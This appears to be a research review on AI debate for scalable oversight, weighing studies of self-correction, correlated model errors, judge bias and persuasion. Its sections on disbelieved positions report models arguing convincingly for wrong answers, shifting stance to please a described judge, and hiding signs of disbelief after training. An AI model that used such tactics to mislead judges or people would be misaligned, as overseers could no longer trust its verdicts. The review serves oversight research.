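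Newer models do better, especially where an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models. On SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a second look removed about 66% of the errors. Pooled over the five models, performance rose on the other benchmarks as well, but the gains were smaller and models often spoiled correct answers. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, as shares of all questions, show how much the task matters:

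| Task | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 17.9% | 0% |
| Reasoning puzzles, open answers | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 12.75% | 13.25% |
| Expert-level questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 8.5% |

Debate might improve on self-review because the critic reads the answer as an opponent's work. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors in text from outside. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) gives the average rate of this blind spot as 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. However, in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), Silver, Sun and colleagues inserted errors into models' own written reasoning, and a range of open models noticed and repaired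 them as they went on writing.

Starting a new conversation may not remove the blind spot. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had a model review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had written, after 150 errors were planted in them. The model reviewed them either in the original conversation or in a new one that contained only the text. On a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, it scored 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in the new one, not a significant difference. Song could not verify all the records behind these figures, and planted errors may not resemble the mistakes a model makes by itself.

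Many models now check their work without being asked. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found such phrases in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Asking Qwen3 and DeepSeek models to verify their own solutions afterwards brought almost no further gain. Models that solved more problems were more likely to approve their own wrong solutions.

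If the critic is a copy of such a model, it has to find mistakes that the proposer missed when checking its own work. It has a stronger reason to look for them than the reviewers in these experiments, who were not rewarded for finding faults. The critic's value in a debate depends on whether it finds more mistakes than the judge would alone, which researchers have measured separately.

### Random errors and shared errors

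A second copy can be useful even without knowing or checking anything more than the first, because some errors are random. Suppose that a model estimates a quantity several times. On average its estimates are off by b, the shared error. Each estimate also has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the random errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

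b² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With b = 2, σ = 3 and ρ = 0, one estimate has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13. Averaging two copies' estimates lowers it to 8.5, and adding more copies can't bring it below 4. If the random errors are correlated, with ρ = 0.5, averaging two copies lowers the expected squared error only to 10.75. Adding more copies then can't bring it below 8.5, the same error that two copies reach when ρ = 0.

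Rauhut and Lorenz (2011) use mean squared error in this way both for a crowd of people and for repeated guesses by one person. For a language model, it also separates what a self-debate might show about the model's belief from what it might show about the truth. If ρ is 0, the average of many estimates approaches the model's settled belief, which equals the truth plus b. Adding copies therefore shows more precisely what the model believes, but doesn't change how far that belief is from the truth.

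A judge in a debate picks an answer instead of averaging, but the distinction still applies. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. Two copies that answer independently will disagree in 48% of cases, and their disagreement can alert the judge. If the model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, the copies will disagree in only 9.5% of cases, and both will give that wrong answer in about 90%.

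In two experiments, copies helped through random variation. In Song's review task, two separate sessions of the same model had in common only 52% of the planted errors that either had found, so a second copy with the same instructions found errors that the first had missed. Huang and colleagues compared a consensus debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, using nine responses in each case. On school mathematics, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, the debate reached 83.0% and the vote reached 88.2%. In that experiment, copies helped more when they did not read one another's answers. This result is only weak evidence about judged debates, but any gain from self-debate should be compared with the gain from voting among the same number of copies.

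### Second thoughts in people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes a study in which Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. The delay presumably made the second guess more independent of the first, which corresponds to a lower ρ in the formula.

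Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether it helps to argue against oneself. They had students guess the dates of 40 historical events. Half the students then had to assume their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Averaging both guesses reduced their error by 4.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for students who simply guessed again. Averaging a student's first guess with another person's reduced the error by 7.1 points.

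But White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found no benefit from the instruction to argue. Students who guessed again without that instruction had repeated their first answer about 20% of the time, which pulled the original measure of their improvement toward zero. On a measure without this problem, both groups improved by 5.1 years. Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, say there is still controversy over how to measure such effects and how robust they are, but they too found that two people do better than one person who guesses twice. The evidence from people therefore supports a second guess, and a second person more strongly, but it is unclear whether arguing against oneself adds anything.

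### How often models make the same mistakes

If different AI models made unrelated mistakes, replacing one copy with another model would remove most of the shared error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes overlap a great deal. The study analysed answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the second, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

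Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. They did not compare any model with its own copy. The closest case may be a Llama model and a later version that can also read images. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure, called CAPA, therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

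CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each question has five options, two such models with unrelated mistakes would both be right on 81% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 0.25%, so they would agree on 81.25%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.8125) / 0.1875, or about 0.47. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

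Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though both more than 90% accurate on past stock-market prices, failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Using a different model therefore only partly fixes the problem of shared errors, and experiments with mixed teams test how much it helps in practice.

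These figures do not show that a debate between copies must fail, because Goel and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions and left debate to future work. Even if every copy of a model would choose the same wrong answer, a copy told to defend the right one might still find evidence that persuades a judge. Shared error matters most when the copies have to come up with the answers and objections themselves.

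### When the judge resembles the debaters

A judge may make the same mistakes as the debaters, particularly if it is a smaller model from the same family. Kim and colleagues simulated AI judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the judge.

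Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The study does not show that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to the judge without also changing its abilities.

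Researchers also worry that AI judges prefer their own text. This is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may be the better one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. Without this comparison, a judge that simply misjudges a hard question can look biased.

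The results depend heavily on such controls. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave to their own and to others' answers. Before controls, the models ranged from Kimi K2.6, which scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than others', to a small Qwen model, which scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the controls were applied. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared where a judge ranked its own medical answer with where other judges ranked it, and found self-preference in every judge it tested. The size of this preference varied between judges, and two alternative measures gave different results. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites work that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favour models from their own family.

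However large self-preference is, it should distort a self-debate less than a cross-model debate. The same model writes both sides of a self-debate, so a judge's preference for that model's style shouldn't favour either side. In a cross-model debate, the same judge might favour the debater whose writing is more like its own.

Shared mistakes do not cancel in this way. In the example of the false total, if the judge were a third copy with the same flaw, it would also misread the 700th number, and would confirm the total even if the debate reached that number.

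## Does a model argue as well for what it disbelieves as for what it believes?

Two copies of a model will usually give the same answer to a question if nobody tells them which side to take. When they are assigned different answers to debate, one copy therefore defends what the model believes and the other argues against it. If the model argues better for what it believes, the judge will tend to side with the first copy, so the verdict will usually be wrong when the model's belief is wrong.

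### Tracking belief and tracking truth

Suppose a model debates itself on a set of two-answer questions and is right on 80% of them. In 90% of the debates, the judge picks the side the model believes, and this rate is the same whether the model is right or wrong. The judge is then right on 90% of the questions the model gets right but only 10% of those it gets wrong, where the right answer is the one the model disbelieves. The judge's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

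Another judge might pick the correct side 74% of the time regardless of what the model believes. Both judges would be equally accurate overall, but the second would catch about three-quarters of the model's mistakes and the first only a tenth.

A stronger link between belief and persuasiveness can raise overall accuracy while making judges worse at catching the model's mistakes. If the first judge always picked the side the model believes, overall accuracy would rise from 74% to 80%, but accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong would fall from 10% to zero. Researchers could get the same 80% by asking the model directly, as long as it answers honestly. A debate that the believed side always wins therefore can't correct an honest mistake, and is most useful with a model that might say something it doesn't believe, perhaps because its training rewarded it for pleasing evaluators.

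For this reason, researchers should report the judge's accuracy separately for the questions that the model gets wrong when it has no assigned side. This requires a lot of questions. If a model answers 95% of 500 questions correctly, it gets only 25 wrong, and a measured judge accuracy of 50% on those 25 would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. Experiments in which the debaters read a source text hidden from the judge are also poorly suited for this, because debaters who have read the text will usually believe the correct answer.

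The distinction seems to matter in practice. In the open consultancies of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), the consultant chose which answer to defend, and it convinced judges about equally whether that answer was right or wrong. We would expect this if a model's persuasiveness depended on what it believes. But the consultant had no opponent, so the result may not hold in debate.

### Debates about moral questions

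A debater lies only if it believes its answer is false, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, but many debate experiments treat defending any incorrect answer as lying. To study belief separately from truth, Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The rest were contentious matters of opinion.

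The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. To find out what each model believed, the researchers asked it every question five times and took the most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its position. Only 145 of the original 300 questions remained, which suggests that many of the models' views depended on the wording. The researchers call this way of measuring beliefs relatively weak, but it is more careful than asking a model once.

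They also tested whether a model reveals its belief when it chooses a side. Before some debates and consultancies, they asked a model which position it wanted to defend and described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own. In one case, the model put duty before retribution, and they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the position that such a judge would like, but rarely switched without a description.

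This complicates experiments that let the debater choose its answer, because a model that knows something about the judge may choose the side the judge would most easily accept. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to stay objective and did not take on the role described.

Every model debated each of the others. The researchers compared two formats. In sequential debates, one model spoke first in each round and the other could reply to that argument. The judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. In simultaneous debates, both models wrote without seeing the other's argument for that round. Each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate in both orders, which made 24 verdicts per question.

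The researchers summarised the verdicts with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. The model behind these ratings gives debater 1 the following chance of beating debater 2, where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings:

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

In the simultaneous debates, o3 had by far the highest rating, at 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. When the researchers rated each model separately for arguing for and against its beliefs, all four had higher ratings when they argued for them. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both defended what they believed, but it did much worse when it argued against its beliefs. Consultants also won more often with positions they believed.

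### Better arguments for the disbelieved side

Other results from the same study make it doubtful that the models argued better for what they believed. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question, without being told which side that model believed. It consistently rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

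Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human lying, which takes mental effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories. They doubt that this applies straightforwardly to AI systems. Alternatively, an unpopular position may need more explanation, whoever defends it.

If the arguments were no better, the judge's own views may explain much of why models won more often when arguing for what they believed. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of which models were debating and which side each had. The figure was 86% in sequential debates and 78% in consultancy. The lowest possible figure was 50%, since each question had two possible answers.

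One question was whether a court judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. The debating models put obeying the law first. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which judged the debates, very likely would too, so it may well have sided with whichever model argued against taking the bribe. That would have counted as a win for a model arguing for its belief. On questions like this, a belief that the debaters share with Haiku could produce the whole advantage, even if the models argued equally well for both sides.

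The study also differs from a self-debate, in which exactly one side argues for the model's belief, if it has a settled one. When two different models debate, both may believe the positions they defend, or neither may. The prompts forbade the debaters to concede, which removed one way disbelief might have shown. The results give some reason to expect verdicts in self-debates to lean toward the model's belief, but they do not show that the arguments cause this.

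### Persuading people of true and false answers

Questions with known answers allow a more direct comparison. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader. For each question, the persuader had instructions to steer them toward either the right or the wrong answer. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one.

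Part of the gap must come from what people already knew, so it overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth. If people would have answered 71% of the questions correctly and 29% incorrectly on their own, Claude shifted their answers by about 17 percentage points in either direction. If they would have done better than that, Claude was more effective at misleading them than at helping them.

The researchers also paid people for successful persuasion, and their success rates were 85.1% when they argued for right answers and 35.4% for wrong ones. Claude's lead over them was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer, which doesn't suggest that it struggles to defend falsehoods.

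*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, many of which people tend to get wrong. Participants answered all of them, then discussed five with an adviser. Unlike earlier work, the study found only limited evidence that arguing for the truth helps. AI advisers did better arguing for true answers only when participants had been very confident in their original answers. Some false answers were hard to defend coherently, but this did not give true answers a general advantage.

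In the same experiments, participants learned to trust accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones only when the researchers told them the right answer after each conversation. Without this feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. A judge in a real debate usually isn't told the right answer.

In both studies, the researchers assigned answers by whether they were true and did not report what the model believed about each one. Neither study had an opponent argue back. An opponent can expose a weak case, but only by using the evidence well. Khan and colleagues traced most of their human judges' wrong verdicts in debates to poor arguing by the debater with the correct answer. Often that debater failed to use a quotation from the story that would have settled the matter. A debater that also disbelieved its answer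 would presumably be even less likely to find the right quotation.

### Turning a model's own arguments against it

A model may argue for a claim it disbelieves well enough to fool a copy of itself. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Flips?* with seven models and 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

The researchers had a model write an argument of one, three, five or ten sentences for each wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the model answered the question without seeing any argument. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it one of these arguments, with a short remark that the reasoning supported another option, and asked the question again. They counted how often the model abandoned its correct answer. In a second version, they also told the model that it had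 written the argument itself in an earlier session.

| Model | Abandoned a right answer | Did so when told the argument was its own | Refused to write the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | 4.6% |
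| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | 13.1% |

The test included only questions the model had answered correctly, so each of these arguments went against the answer the model gave on its own. They still changed the most stable model's answers in more than one case in six. A copy arguing against the model's belief can evidently persuade the model.

These rates also reflect how easily each model changes its answer. Ten-sentence arguments worked only slightly better than single sentences, with average rates of 50.2% and 48.4%. Llama 3.1 8B gave up almost every correct answer regardless of argument length, which looks more like deference than persuasion.

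The quality of the argument still made some difference. For each question, the researchers picked the argument that had changed the answers of the most models. These arguments raised the average rate from 50.2% to 61.5%. GPT-5.1 had written almost a quarter of them, although it was one of the hardest models to sway.

Every model was more likely to give way when told that it had written the argument itself, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for the two smaller Qwen models, at 18.7 and 15.0 points. In a self-debate, debaters told that they are copies of the same model might therefore see opposing arguments as their own and accept them more readily.

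The researchers also challenged each model with ten-sentence arguments from the other six. On average, these were no more persuasive than the model's own arguments (a difference of −1.6 points). But Llama 3.3 70B gave way 4.0 points more often to other models' arguments than to its own, and Qwen3.5 4B did so 10.2 points less often. Differences between the challenged models accounted for about 77% of the variation in these tests, and differences between the models that wrote the arguments accounted for only 12%.

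The subject also made a large difference. Models abandoned 20.9% of their correct answers in elementary mathematics but 80.8% in a set of questions about moral disputes. A misleading argument is less likely to persuade a model that can check the answer by calculation. Models were also more likely to abandon their first answer if they had hedged it more, so the test probably measures in part how firmly a model believed its answer to begin with.

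The experiment has two limitations that matter for debate. All models ran with reasoning off, so they had less chance to check the argument before answering again. With reasoning on, they might well have kept more of their correct answers. Each model also saw just one argument for the wrong option, with no reply, whereas in a judged debate the second copy could rebut it.

Nikeghbal and colleagues also left out the reverse case, where a model starts with a wrong answer and reads an argument for the right one. Self-debate would have to work in this case to correct the model. An argument from the disbelieved side could bring models closer to the truth if they gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. If they gave up both equally readily, such arguments would mostly make their answers less stable.

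### Both copies expect to win

A judge might hope to learn from each side's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning as a percentage. In one condition, each model debated an identical copy, and the prompt told both sides that their opponent was equally capable.

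Only one side can win, so the two figures should average 50%. Instead, the debaters started at 64.1% on average and rose to 75.2% after two more rounds in which they had read the opposing case. In 35% of these self-debates, both copies finished above 75%. When the prompt told them their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%, although no debate ended with both above 75%.

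Confidence rose less, by about 3 points over the debate, when the researchers also asked the models to consider why their opponent might win. The overconfidence therefore seems to come partly from considering only one's own side. The researchers' comparison with human debaters might suggest the same. In an earlier study they cite, college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average.

The models' private notes were not a reliable guide to their confidence either. In the self-debates, when a model's notes contained a numerical estimate, the figure it then submitted differed from that estimate 17.6% of the time.

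Prasad and Nguyen did not measure which side each model believed, so their results can't show whether a copy that argues against its belief is less confident than its opponent. The results also can't show whether the more confident side deserved to win, because the motions had no correct answers, and the AI judges often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. But if both copies commonly claim to be winning, a judge learns very little when one of them says it is confident.

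In "Who Flips?", models without an assigned side often dropped a correct answer after reading one opposing argument. Models with an assigned side instead became more confident of winning as they read more of the opposing case. The tasks and most of the models were different, and a model can expect to win without believing its claim. Still, the results suggest that how convinced a debater seems may depend more on its assigned role than on what the model would say without one.

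### Refusals, slips and drift

A model may also show that it disbelieves an answer by refusing to argue for it, admitting that the other side is right, or gradually moving toward the other side's position.

Refusals are a poor guide to what a model knows. The models in "Who Flips?" refused to write 13.5% of the requested arguments on questions that they answered correctly and 11.6% on questions that they got wrong. Models that refused more often to argue for a wrong answer were not better at resisting the argument later. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often and changed its answer most often, while GPT-5.1 almost never refused and usually kept its answer. "Who Flips?" requested arguments only for wrong options, so it remains unclear how often a model refuses to defend a correct answer that it believes is wrong.

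A model's slips can be more revealing. In their 2026 training experiments, Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give wrong answers to mathematics problems. Before training had much effect, these proposers made inferences that their working did not support, or left out important steps. Sometimes they revealed the instruction outright, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A judge who sees such a remark learns that the proposer does not believe its answer.

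*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) found that a model playing a partisan can drift toward its own view. GPT-3.5 played a Republican, a Democrat and a default participant with no party, and all three repeatedly rated their views from 0 to 10. When the default participant leaned toward one party, the other party's participant tended to move a long way in that direction. When the default participant did not lean either way, both partisans moved toward the middle. The drift occurred even without the default participant in the discussion.

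*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a similar pattern with newer models. Agents playing Republicans consistently moved toward the Democrats' positions, while those playing Democrats or neutral participants mostly stayed where they had started. Neutral agents did not side more with the partisan running on the same model, so the drift does not seem to come from copies recognising each other.

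The participants in these simulations didn't have to persuade a judge, so they had less reason than debaters to keep their positions. If the two sides drifted in a judged self-debate, the judge would have little to choose between. Rules against drift, such as the ban on concessions in the moral debates or the consistency rule in the 2026 debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, keep the two positions distinct, but they also hide a sign of what the model believes.

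When copies of a model disagree, the one that concedes is not necessarily the one that is wrong. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss a debate after reading it. They used prompts to give some judges a correct general belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the correct belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven copies, the figures for judges in the minority were 16.5% and 8.6%.

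False claims may have been more persuasive here, but the researchers acknowledge that the prompts may also have instilled the false beliefs more firmly than the correct ones. The panels were closer to a consensus debate than to a judged one, since no judge gained anything by holding out. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that when one copy gives in to another, the one that prevailed had the better answer.

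### What a judge can learn from a concession

Suppose a copy of the earlier model, which is right on 80% of questions, concedes in 30% of the debates in which it argues against the model's belief, but in only 2% of those in which it argues for it. Suppose also that whether one copy concedes doesn't depend on whether the other does, or on whether the belief is true. When only one copy concedes, it is the one arguing against the model's belief about 95% of the time, so the concession is strong evidence of what the model believes.

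A copy's concession is a weaker sign of what is true than of what the model believes. If the judge always decides against the copy that concedes, the verdict will be right about 77% of the time. On questions the model gets wrong, the verdict will be right only about 5% of the time, because the copy that concedes is nearly always the one defending the correct answer. Even a perfect sign of belief would bring overall accuracy only to 80%, and the judge would accept all of the model's mistakes.

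A judge can learn more from a concession by looking at the reason for it. If the proposer in the example of the faulty function concedes because of the list −3, −5, the judge can check that reason. If a copy admits that the other side is right without giving a reason, or stops defending its position, the judge learns only what the model probably believes.

Training may remove even this sign. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end, even when they prompted it to confirm correct solutions.

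## Do weaker judges decide better after one model has argued both sides?

When researchers prompt copies of one model to debate, without training them to, weaker judges usually gain if the debaters have read a text the judges cannot see. Judges who see everything the debaters see gain less, and some do worse than they would without the debate.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters. The debaters read the story, but the human judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. When the debaters were people, most of them experienced in competitive debate, judges found the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% after consultancy. The researchers also ran 87 debates with GPT-4 on both sides. Judges were right after 78% of these self-debates and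 80% of consultancies with GPT-4, which is no detectable difference.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended the wrong answer, judges were right 60% of the time. The scoring rule subtracted a little from judges' scores for every extra round, and the average judge would have scored higher by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start than by reading a debate between copies of GPT-4.

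A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a much better result from copies of one model. They used stories from the same collection, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the version most likely to persuade. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After self-debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
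| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy. But their confidence helped indicate whether they were right. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. Greater persuasiveness made AI judges more accurate in self-debates but less accurate in consultancies. In the earlier comparison between GPT-4 and people, the more skilled human debaters likewise raised judges' accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. These results are encouraging for training debaters to win. But when Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 on a wider range of tasks, stronger debaters raised accuracy only modestly, and made little difference where the judge could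 see all the material.

### What the hidden text contributes

Suppose two copies of a model debate why the captain in a story turns back. One says the captain was afraid. The other says the ship was short of fuel, and quotes the line in which the gauge reads empty. The judge now has a decisive fact and knows it really comes from the story. The first copy can quote only what is in the story, so it will struggle to find evidence as strong.

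Debate helps the judge by supplying information and by setting the two sides' interests against each other, which gives each a reason to pick the passages that hurt the other most. Without an opponent, a dishonest consultant can leave out the passages that hurt its case. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies to judges failing to get key evidence out of the consultant.

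This depends on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to check. They expect useful debates to need some equivalent, such as trusted data or experimental results.

Judges decide better after reading the text than after a debate about it, even when the debate includes genuine quotations. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, an AI judge that read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between judging without the story and judging after reading it. Kenton and colleagues found that all of their judges, including the weakest, did best when they read the article themselves. A debate is more useful when the judge cannot read everything. In the debates between people, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average.

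Both copies have read the story and usually know the answer, so the judge's success shows that a copy can expose a lie about a text it can read. It gives little evidence about whether debate would expose mistakes that both copies make.

### When the judge sees what the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate each other on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same material as the debaters, so its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

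With a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better after a debate than alone. On the text tasks without one, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after a debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging two copies of itself, did worse.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a third copy of the model that was debating, was already as capable as the debaters. The two judges in between are closest to the case scalable oversight is meant for, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. More rounds did not help, and asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict made no difference or made them worse. The researchers suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models tuned to answer questions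 directly.

The researchers in this study asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and sorted the debates by whether its answer was right. Judges noticed its wrong answers far more often after a debate than after an open consultancy, but they did slightly worse after a debate when its answer was right. Overall, judges were about equally accurate with the two methods on tasks without a hidden article, and more accurate with open consultancy on tasks with one.

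A copy arguing against the model's belief can therefore win when the belief is false, even if models argue somewhat better for what they believe. Training on these verdicts would reinforce fewer of the model's mistakes than training on verdicts from open consultancy. But the experiment's rules gave the opposing copy the correct answer, and outside an experiment it would have to find that answer itself.

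### Judges who already have a view

Judges come to most important questions with opinions, unlike questions about a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o debate 121 claims about COVID-19, with reference sources to cite. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. They judged each claim before and after three rounds of debate, in which they could question the debaters.

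Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics about equally, by 7 points, but the two groups reacted differently to a consultant. Mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. Final accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges. For sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, which was not significant. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

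Carro and colleagues also removed the hidden sources. In their 2026 study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers recruited 507 people across five experiments and balanced each group so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person judged one debate.

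Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028) among people who read a debate on their own. Among people who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group's improvement is large, but the group happened to start well below chance (50%) and finished less than 8 points above it. When the researchers asked a different question about the same topic after the debate, 58.4% answered correctly, too few to rule out chance. As in the earlier study of stories, confident verdicts were more often correct. After the debate, 75% of judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

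AI judges reading the same debates started from a much higher level, and most of them gained little:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, although Claude Sonnet 4's drop came close to significance (p = .068). Consultancy, the usual baseline for debate, also reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and debate did no better than consultancy for this judge.

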